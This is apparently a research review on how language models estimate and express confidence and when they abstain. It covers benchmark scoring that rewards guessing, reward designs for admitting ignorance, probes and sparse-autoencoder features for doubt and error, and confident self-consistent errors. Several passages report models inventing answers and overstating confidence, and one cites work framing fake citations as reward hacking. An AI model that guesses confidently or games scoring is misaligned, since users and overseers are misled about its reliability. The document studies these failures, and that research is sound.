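| Qwen 80B | 658 | 401 | 161 | 438 |

All four models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been lower. For GPT-4o, ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. It still left a lot unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of only 0.106, where 0 means that confidence doesn't help predict abstention at all.

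The fitted curve also gives each model an implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. Using confidence $C$ alone, the fit for GPT-4o is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.75-4.87\,C)}}$$

This equals one half when $C$ is 2.75 / 4.87, or about 56%. The study reports a threshold of about 77% for GPT-4o, from a version that also includes difficulty. Difficulty has so little effect that it is hard to see why including it should move the threshold so far. The thresholds for Gemma (38.6%) and DeepSeek (74.2%) are consistent with their fits. At 60% confidence, Gemma would therefore usually answer and DeepSeek would usually abstain.

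The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time when invited to. The finding that abstention follows confidence therefore applies to models that abstain fairly often.

The models also lost many right answers by abstaining. On balance, GPT-4o gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, and DeepSeek gave up 539 to avoid 281. Only Gemma lost about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, at 135 and 137. The accuracy of the answers GPT-4o gave rose only from 64% to 69%.

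This is surprising, because the study reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. At that level, a model that answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident should be right about nine times out of ten. Either GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence or the 0.90 overstates how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma, the study gives 0.81 on the calibration questions and 0.62 in a later analysis. The prompt may also have contributed, because a model told that some questions have no correct option might choose the fifth option to mean "none of these" rather than "I don't know".

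### Steering and instructed thresholds

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma with a vector built from 50 questions it had answered correctly. On 25 of them the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it only barely did. The researchers then added or subtracted the vector on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, and on between 7.0% and 66.5% with it.

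When Gemma was most cautious, it answered 33.5% of the questions, and 59.2% of those answers were right. When it was least cautious, it answered 93%, and 53.7% were right. Its correct answers rose from about 20% of all questions to about 50%, so the extra answers were right about half the time. That is not much worse than its accuracy when most cautious, which shows that Gemma's choice of which questions to answer had little to do with its ability to answer them.

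The study used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, to examine how steering works. It found that 67.1% of the effect came through a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% through a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma always took the most probable option and so abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than the best answer. The "shift in confidence" is the change in the difference between those two probabilities, so it was bound to predict abstention well. The steering vector has a similar problem, since the researchers built it from the model's preference for answering over abstaining. The results show that a direction in Gemma's activations controls whether it abstains, but they are weaker evidence that this direction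 represents confidence in the answer.

The fourth phase avoids this difficulty. The researchers told the models to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it exceeded a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions a model would decline. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a statistical model that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.11 to 0.24. A fixed habit of refusing certain topics wouldn't produce this pattern, because the questions stayed the same while the threshold changed.

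But the models followed the instruction loosely. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time even when it was 80% confident. Raising the threshold by ten points increased the accuracy of its answers by only about one point. In a model that followed the rule exactly, one point of confidence would offset one point of threshold, a ratio of 1. The fitted ratios were 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

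Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. The fourth-phase results for Gemma therefore reflect a favourable prompt, and the model may abstain much less when a user asks it to be careful in different words.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. It predicted whether an answer was right less well than that probability did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. This agrees with Kumaran's later finding that ratings partly reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer. Gemma's activations just before the answer contained information about both measures. But once the researchers accounted for both, any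 remaining information about correctness in the activations predicted abstention at close to chance (AUROC 0.51). Gemma therefore seems to decide whether to abstain based on its confidence, without using separate information about whether the answer is right.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, whose lower bound explains why base models make things up, also offer an explanation for why models keep guessing after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model is asked what month someone was born in, and its best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing gives the higher expected score, as it would with any chance above zero.

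A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, then answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table shows the average score for answering, with "I don't know" worth zero throughout:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
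| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 1 point for an error, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. Giving 75% of a point for abstaining and nothing for an error leads to the same decisions as the penalty of 3.

Under these rules, with a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-4o would have scored 274 points on the quiz when it had to answer and 166 when it could abstain. Abstaining would have raised its score only if the penalty were above about 1.5 points. The prompt did not specify a penalty, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o was too cautious.

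Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine included SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply with an invented detail.

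Two OpenAI models show how this can mislead. On the original SimpleQA, with no options to choose from, Kalai and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

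Some school examinations have penalized errors for years. In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right amount of caution depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. Stating the penalty lets the test measure whether the model adjusts to it. Otherwise, a model can lose points just because its caution suits a different penalty from the examiner's. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because developers give less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

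Researchers tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) to show how accuracy scores discourage caution. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Accuracy fell because some of the withheld answers were right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

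Models vary widely in their willingness to abstain, even on questions that should be easy to decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbes and allowed "NA" as a reply. The models claimed some knowledge of the microbe in 34% of cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names and Grok 4 rejected 96%, while the small GPT-5 nano did best at 99.5%. A model with little knowledge can easily recognise when it has none about a subject, as Kalai and colleagues also argue.

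Llama 3.2 3B did worst, rejecting only 8% of the invented names. Kazei had found that the same model refused nearly all the questions about recent events that it couldn't answer correctly. If a model can decline reliably on one task and rarely on another, a single abstention rate is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. A test that uses only invented names also can't measure excessive caution, because a model that replied "NA" to everything would get a perfect score. The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and their results may not apply to the models that have replaced them.

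### Is the scoring to blame?

The arithmetic of guessing is sound, but it is less certain that it explains how models behave, because benchmarks don't train models. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise benchmark scores, and that these choices favour guessing. This is a plausible account of how companies work, but measuring the strength of the effect would require evidence from inside them.

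A model may invent a reference because it can't retrieve the real one or because training has taught it that inventing one earns more reward than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply is different. The paper presents this comparison as a complement to the argument about scoring.

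*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the scoring account beside two rival explanations. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and others that no computable model can match every computable set of right answers. The proof leaves room for abstention, because a model that says "I don't know" fails to match the right answer without saying anything false. The other explanation is that people who rate replies during training tend to prefer those that agree with them. That pressure would remain even if every benchmark penalised errors.

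Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a commercial objection, arguing that users want confident answers to every question and that working out how certain an answer is takes extra computation. The point about computation fits the safeguard described above, which needs two answers and a comparison where one answer would otherwise do. It is weaker against methods that need only one pass through the network, such as the probes of Kossen and colleagues. The article also accepts that the extra computation would be worthwhile in fields where errors are expensive.

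### Changing the reward

The most direct evidence that incentives matter comes from experiments that change what training rewards. Kang and colleagues showed on a small scale that a model learns to guess or abstain depending on how its answers are scored. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) later applied a similar idea to Qwen3-8B. On short factual questions, the model received a reward of 1 for answering correctly or admitting uncertainty, and 0 for answering incorrectly.

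Before this training the model rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the PopQA questions it did answer, its accuracy was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before the training. On GPQA it was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. If we assume that it answered almost everything before the training, its wrong answers on PopQA fell from about 78% of all questions to 27%, and its right answers fell from about 22% to 18%.

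That is a much better tradeoff than GPT-4o's in the quiz. It also supports Kazei's suspicion that post-training explains why Qwen3 models so rarely refuse. The model must have had some usable signal of which questions it would get wrong, and its original training had done little to make it use that signal.

This reward, however, always gives 1 point for abstaining and at most 1 for answering, so a model that maximised it alone would never answer anything. Other parts of the training, or the fact that training stops before the reward is maximised, must keep the model answering.

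*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore varies the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training the models on examples of abstention beforehand could help them abstain when they should, but only if the researchers applied it carefully.

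A reward can also ask for a confidence level along with the answer. Mehul Damani and others proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule like log loss. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

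$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. Suppose the answer is right 70% of the time. A model that says 70% earns 0.49 on average, one that says 90% earns 0.45, and one that says 100% earns 0.40. Under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards all three would earn 0.70, so nothing would discourage the exaggeration.

An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so its expected reward is also highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If log loss replaced the squared term, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. It could earn 0 by giving a plainly false answer and stating zero confidence in it. An honest attempt at the right answer would earn more than that only when the chance of being right was above about 65%. The Brier score avoids this problem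 because its penalty can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues reported that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, since even a 20% guess earns 0.04 points if the model labels it honestly. It leaves the decision to whoever reads the confidence level, which is sensible if the cost of an error varies between users. (What a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy is a separate problem.)

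### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

Most models have had no such training, and ordinary post-training tends to make their token probabilities too extreme. In the best-known early case, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. This is expected when training stops using a proper loss.

The abstention study shows how large the effect can be in later models. The models' original probabilities were too extreme to take at face value, and to calibrate them the researchers had to divide the logits by 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen, 5.1 for Gemma and 29.3 for DeepSeek. If the logits of two options differ by 10, softmax gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99.995%. Dividing the logits by 4.1 lowers this to 92%, and dividing by 29.3 lowers it to 58%.

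Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning generally made token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but less well calibrated. However, it consistently improved the calibration of the confidence that models stated in words or percentages. The researchers think this is because stating confidence requires following an instruction, which base models do badly.

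### Percentages and hedges in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues also examined whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Wording is harder to test than a stated percentage because someone has to judge how much confidence a phrase like "it is probably" conveys. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. About ten people per language then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to express.

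The researchers turned these ranges into a probability distribution for each phrase, so a vague phrase got a wide distribution. They estimated values for new phrases from the most similar ones in the collection, with an average error of 7.5 percentage points.

On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated measure, followed by agreement between ten sampled answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. The models tended to give round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. They sometimes gave their chosen answer a confidence below 25%, which makes no sense because the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

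Asking the model to express its confidence in words also seems to make its token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 when the model only chose a letter, but 0.28 when it also had to word its confidence. A comparison between the model's wording and its token probabilities therefore depends on which prompt produced the probabilities.

The ranking changed when the models had to write their own answers. Hedges then had an ECE of 0.490 and average token probabilities had an ECE of 0.537, both very poor. The poor result for token probabilities is unsurprising, since the probability of a written answer depends partly on how predictable its wording is. Still, the result undermines any general rule that internal confidence is more trustworthy than confidence expressed in words.

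Models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for accuracy, so the gap isn't only due to models knowing less in other languages. Grimbly found a similar gap for African languages, though that study mainly measured discrimination. All seven languages here have large amounts of text online, and the problem may well be worse for languages that don't.

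Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most certain ones. A model that translated its hedges word for word could therefore convey different levels of confidence to readers of different languages, even if its internal confidence were the same.

These comparisons between readers are fairly weak evidence. Each language had only seven to ten annotators after exclusions, and a model wrote the phrases, so phrases meant to be equally strong may not have been. The exclusions are also a concern. The researchers removed people who gave a very certain phrase a minimum below 40% or a very uncertain one a maximum above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi annotators, two of the Chinese and one of the Japanese, but none in the four European languages. Some of the people removed may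 have been careless, but others may have been reading the phrases differently, which is what the study was meant to measure.

### Forecasting success before acting

A model writing code or using tools as an agent often has to decide whether to attempt a task before it has an answer to evaluate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among Claude models, however, overconfidence fell with each new model, and the ability to distinguish the tasks tended to improve.

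In a second experiment, the models received nine contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for solving a task and charging a dollar for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. These payoffs are equivalent to a penalty of 1 on a test, so a model should accept a contract only if its chance of success is above 50%.

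After each accepted contract, the model was told whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline more offers and accepted about half by the fifth contract, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of feedback but hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. No model completely corrected its overconfidence. The models' average forecasts remained above 50% even though they had been failing half the time.

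Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Even a modest ability to tell them apart can increase earnings, but only if the model declines some tasks. For example, a model that accepts 60% of the tasks it can do and 40% of those it can't would earn 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40, or 10 cents per contract. A model with the same forecasts that accepts everything would earn nothing.

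Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts. The models declined when they forecast a loss, and they lost money because their forecasts were too optimistic. This fits the abstention study, in which models acted on their confidence but that confidence was an imperfect predictor of the truth.

In the last experiment, ten models worked through 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast of success after every use of a tool. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models gathered information about each task. All the Claude Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning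 models did no better than the others.

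## Do the signals track error or only the model's own indecision?

A model that acts sensibly on its confidence will still make poor decisions if the confidence measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model answers a question with four options. It puts 0.95 on a wrong option and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three, so the right answer gets less than 0.02. Output consistency measures how concentrated these probabilities are:

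$$C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution over the options and $M$ is the number of options. The entropy is 0.25 in natural-log units and its maximum is 1.39, so the consistency is about 0.82.

If the favoured option had been right, the consistency would still have been 0.82. A signal that tracks error, and not only indecision, should differ depending on whether the favoured option is right.

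The two kinds of signal agree on most questions, because competent models are usually right when they strongly favour one answer. Suppose the favoured option is right on 80% of the questions where a model produces this distribution. Judging by the distribution's shape alone, the best estimate of the probability the model gives the right answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017, or about 0.76. That estimate is calibrated, because it is correct on average, but it is far too high on the one question in five where the favoured option is wrong. Average accuracy can't show which kind of signal a model has, so the test has to include confident errors.

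### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a question before answering it. The questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was measured as the probability it gave to the right option. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and a linear probe on the last layer to bring the prediction closer to this probability. Whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, were held out of training for testing.

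Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out topics. Part of this improvement may come from the switch to a probe rather than from the training.

The trained models still missed many confident errors. On held-out medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions formed a U-shape when plotted against its accuracy. They were high where the model favoured the right option, lower where it was undecided, and high again on many questions where it gave the right option almost no probability. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. A predictor based only on the shape of the distribution would have the same lower limit, as long as the favoured option was right at least a quarter of the time.

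Arithmetic gave the opposite result. These are the correlations for the same model on held-out questions:

| Test questions | Prediction and accuracy | Prediction and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Across the ten models, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by an average of 0.12 for academic and medical questions, but for arithmetic the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

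Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic problems were multiplications by a single digit, close to the harder multiplications and single-digit additions in the training set. Ophthalmology is further from the other medical topics. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on medicine or academic subjects. Across all 38,581 test questions, predictions followed consistency more and accuracy less as distance from the nearest training questions grew, with a correlation of 0.49.

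The order of learning fits this explanation. Predictions already followed consistency early in training. On academic and medical questions, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but on held-out topics their predictions still followed consistency. That looks more like memorising results than learning to detect errors.

A probe on the last layer might simply read consistency from the activations that are about to become logits. To check this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Predictions still followed consistency on medical and academic questions, while the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The link to consistency therefore doesn't come only from activations close to the output. But training also changed the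 layers below the probe, so the result doesn't show that an untrained network carries the same signal at its midpoint.

### Self-knowledge in the first and third person

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a first-person form of self-monitoring, because the model reads a property of its own internal state. That property exists for any question, which would explain why the skill is quick to learn and carries over to new subjects. They compare tracking accuracy to a third-person form. An outside observer who had seen a model's results could learn that it is good at addition and bad at long multiplication, and a model trained on its own results can learn the same thing. This knowledge is useful for similar questions but much less so for other subjects.

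The distinction is helpful, but a record of how the model does on each topic can't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the test sums were of one kind, so a single average would have had no correlation with accuracy within the test. The models must have learned something finer, perhaps how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. Training on 108,000 sums may also have made the networks better at working out which option was right, which is a different skill from learning how accurate they usually are. The study doesn't test this possibility.

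One way to test the first-person account is to check whether a different model could make the same predictions from the same records. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 and found that models had only a small advantage when predicting their own results. Yax and colleagues' experiment did not include this comparison.

They also argue that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently, since it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. This applies only where nothing else in the network conflicts with the false belief, and a model might hold other facts that make its favoured answer unlikely. Their second argument, that a finite system may lack the capacity to represent the limits of its own knowledge fully, is weaker because useful self-knowledge doesn't have to be complete. "I know capital cities but not birthdays" is a short rule that covers millions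 of questions.

The results agree with Kumaran's finding that reported confidence follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. Both studies suggest that confidence can carry information about the model and still fail to reveal the errors that matter most.

### Separate features for doubt and error

If doubt and error are separate inside a network, it should be possible to find features for each. Patel, Chen and colleagues (*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for them in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They sorted about 7,000 exam questions by whether the model was right and whether the entropy of its answer was in the lowest or highest quarter.

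They then made two comparisons. Features more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers were candidates for uncertainty, because the answers in both groups were right. Features more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones were candidates for incorrectness. Some features passed both tests. To see what the features did, the researchers set them to zero while the model answered. The results for Llama were:

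| Features associated with | Number | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | The most damaging single feature cut accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect on accuracy |
| Both | 102 | Suppressing 55 of them together raised accuracy by 1.1 points |

The pattern was the same in Gemma, but suppressing the features associated with both produced a smaller gain, of 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the models.

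The features for incorrectness are the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers tested thousands of features at a significance level of 5% without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features with no connection to errors, between 250 and 500 would pass by chance, depending on the form of the test. Many of the 255 may therefore have no link to mistakes, which would also explain why removing them had no effect. When the researchers divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of these features stayed in the same category. Most of the others moved into the group associated with both errors and high entropy, so a feature's group depends heavily on the entropy cutoff.

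The large losses from suppressing uncertainty features are also hard to interpret. The worst occurred in the last layers, where a feature may carry part of the answer as well as any information about doubt. The randomly chosen features used for comparison had all passed a screening for harmlessness, so the comparison can't show how unusual a loss of 10 points is.

Suppressing the 55 features associated with both indecision and error cut Llama's average entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Patel and colleagues present this as an improvement in the output. But an average entropy of 0.205 is possible only if the favoured option has an average probability of at least 85%, so the model was overconfident by at least 22 points after the intervention. This is good evidence that a model can become much more decided without becoming much more accurate.

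The same group of features also helped in deciding which questions to answer. A classifier using just three of them, from a layer a little past the middle of the network, estimated the chance that Llama was right. When the model answered only if the estimate was at least 60%, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but it answered only 53% of the questions. On the 7,021 test questions, this rule withheld about 1,980 wrong answers and 1,330 right ones. Giving the model an "I don't know" option raised accuracy only to 64%, with 91% of the questions answered.

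The three features had an AUROC of 0.787, while the entropy of the output alone reached 0.805, so a rule based on entropy would probably have worked about as well. The result above therefore does not show that the features detect errors that the output conceals. Features associated only with incorrectness predicted errors at close to chance, and the useful part of the signal was tied to the model's indecision.

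Both studies used small models and multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice makes consistency easy to calculate, but it also includes the right answer among the options and prevents the model from inventing an answer. A feature that has no effect on multiple-choice answers might matter when a model writes a long answer.

### Is the question unclear, or is the knowledge missing?

A signal of a model's own ignorance should also respond differently to a missing fact and to a question that has several good answers.

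Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, studied this in ordinary text, where nobody has labelled the source of the uncertainty, by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be unsure while a large one is confident, which suggests that the small model lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", both should be unsure, because many continuations are reasonable.

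Researchers trained a linear probe on LLaMA 7B's activations at tokens where the model's entropy was 2 to 3 bits. The probe predicted whether a model with 30 or 65 billion parameters would be nearly certain at those tokens. Its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for the small model's own entropy. It still reached about 0.8 on computer code, although it had trained only on Wikipedia. The main test was easier because it left out cases where the large model was only somewhat sure. Including them lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%.

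The probe may only be detecting that the text calls for a name or a date. That would still be useful, because a model that registers both that there is one right answer and that its own probabilities are spread out has enough information to infer that it lacks the answer. But the method can't detect confident errors, because it starts from tokens on which the model is already unsure.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model. They put one of the small model's candidate tokens into an earlier copy of the prompt, as a hint, and measured how strongly the model then copied it. A model should be more likely to copy the hint when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are valid. The test had an AUROC of about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B but was close to chance with the Pythia models, so it doesn't work for language models in general.

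*Why Don't You Know?* made the comparison for whole answers, using 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question had a single answer and another accepted several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Annotators made sure that the third lacked the context anyone would need to choose between its possible readings. The subject and format stayed the same within each set, so they can't explain the differences in uncertainty scores.

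The study tested 16 ways of scoring uncertainty on five models. It measured how well each score identified the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.59 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on those with several. The result for the models' stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. When ambiguous questions were mixed with single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.44 and stated confidence 0.42. The models almost never asked for clarification of the ambiguous questions, and the consistency of their answers hid the ambiguity.

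Models might do better if asked to name the cause. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 18 models to answer each question or say whether the obstacle was "data" (the question was unclear or incomplete) or "model" (the question was sound but too hard for the model). The answerable questions were difficult factual ones, asked without web access, and olympiad mathematics problems. The unanswerable ones included school maths problems with a missing condition.

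They scored each label with F1, which combines how many of the relevant cases a model finds with how many of its labels are right. The scores gave equal weight to the two kinds of question. A model that wrote "data" every time would therefore find every unanswerable question and be right half the time, for an F1 of 66.7%. The last row of the table shows this baseline:

| Model | Factual: "data" | Factual: "model" | Reasoning: "data" | Reasoning: "model" |
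|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking mode | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking mode | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Always "data" | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

Many of the scores on unclear questions are barely above the baseline, though Ren and colleagues describe performance on them as reasonable. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly better on both labels. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly identified a reasoning problem as beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training strongly biases models towards treating problems as solvable, so they attribute their failures to the question.

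Their examples show mistakes in both directions. One problem compares how much chocolate two people make but never gives either person's rate. Models introduced variables for the missing amounts and then cited their own inability to find them. Another question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague.

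The score for "model" covers every answerable question that the model failed, including those it got wrong without noticing any difficulty. A low score can therefore reflect confident errors as well as doubts that the model attributed to the wrong source. The answerable and unanswerable questions also came from different collections, so a model could sometimes tell them apart by style. The matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?* avoid this problem.

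Ren and colleagues improved the labelling by training two Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 point for a right answer or a correct label, 0 for saying "model" on a problem that had an answer, and −1 for any other reply. Under this rule, attempting an answerable problem scores better on average than saying "model" when the chance of being right is above 50%. The training used only maths problems, but the score for "model" also rose on factual questions, from 7.6% to 20.7% in the smaller Qwen and from 35.6% to 54.1% in the larger one, and accuracy did not fall. The models therefore had some usable information about the source of their difficulty, although their labels remained far from reliable.

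### Can activations expose a confident error?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like the one in the opening example. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. As Qwen and Llama models grew larger, other errors became much less common, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

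The definition includes some errors that are less confident than it suggests, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. With four options, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 at the usual temperature of 1 would appear in all 15 samples about 73% of the time.

They compared several methods on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

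| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy could not have worked on this test, because all the wrong answers came from questions on which the model's samples agreed, while some right answers came from questions on which they didn't. If the samples agreed perfectly for 90% of the right answers, those answers would tie with the wrong ones and the other 10% would rank as less certain than the wrong ones, giving an AUROC of 0.45.

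The probes did worse on these errors than on others but clearly better than chance, even on questions they had not trained on. This is the best evidence here that activations contain information about error beyond the model's indecision. It also fits the finding that activations after an answer predict which of its own mistakes Gemma will reject.

But the information may not be specific to the model that made the error. When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, a probe of its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A probe of Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model given only the questions and Qwen's answers, scored 0.813. Much of the first probe's performance could therefore come from features of the text, such as the difficulty of the question and the plausibility of the answer. A probe of Llama 3.1 70B scored higher, at 0.874, presumably because that model encodes more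 knowledge.

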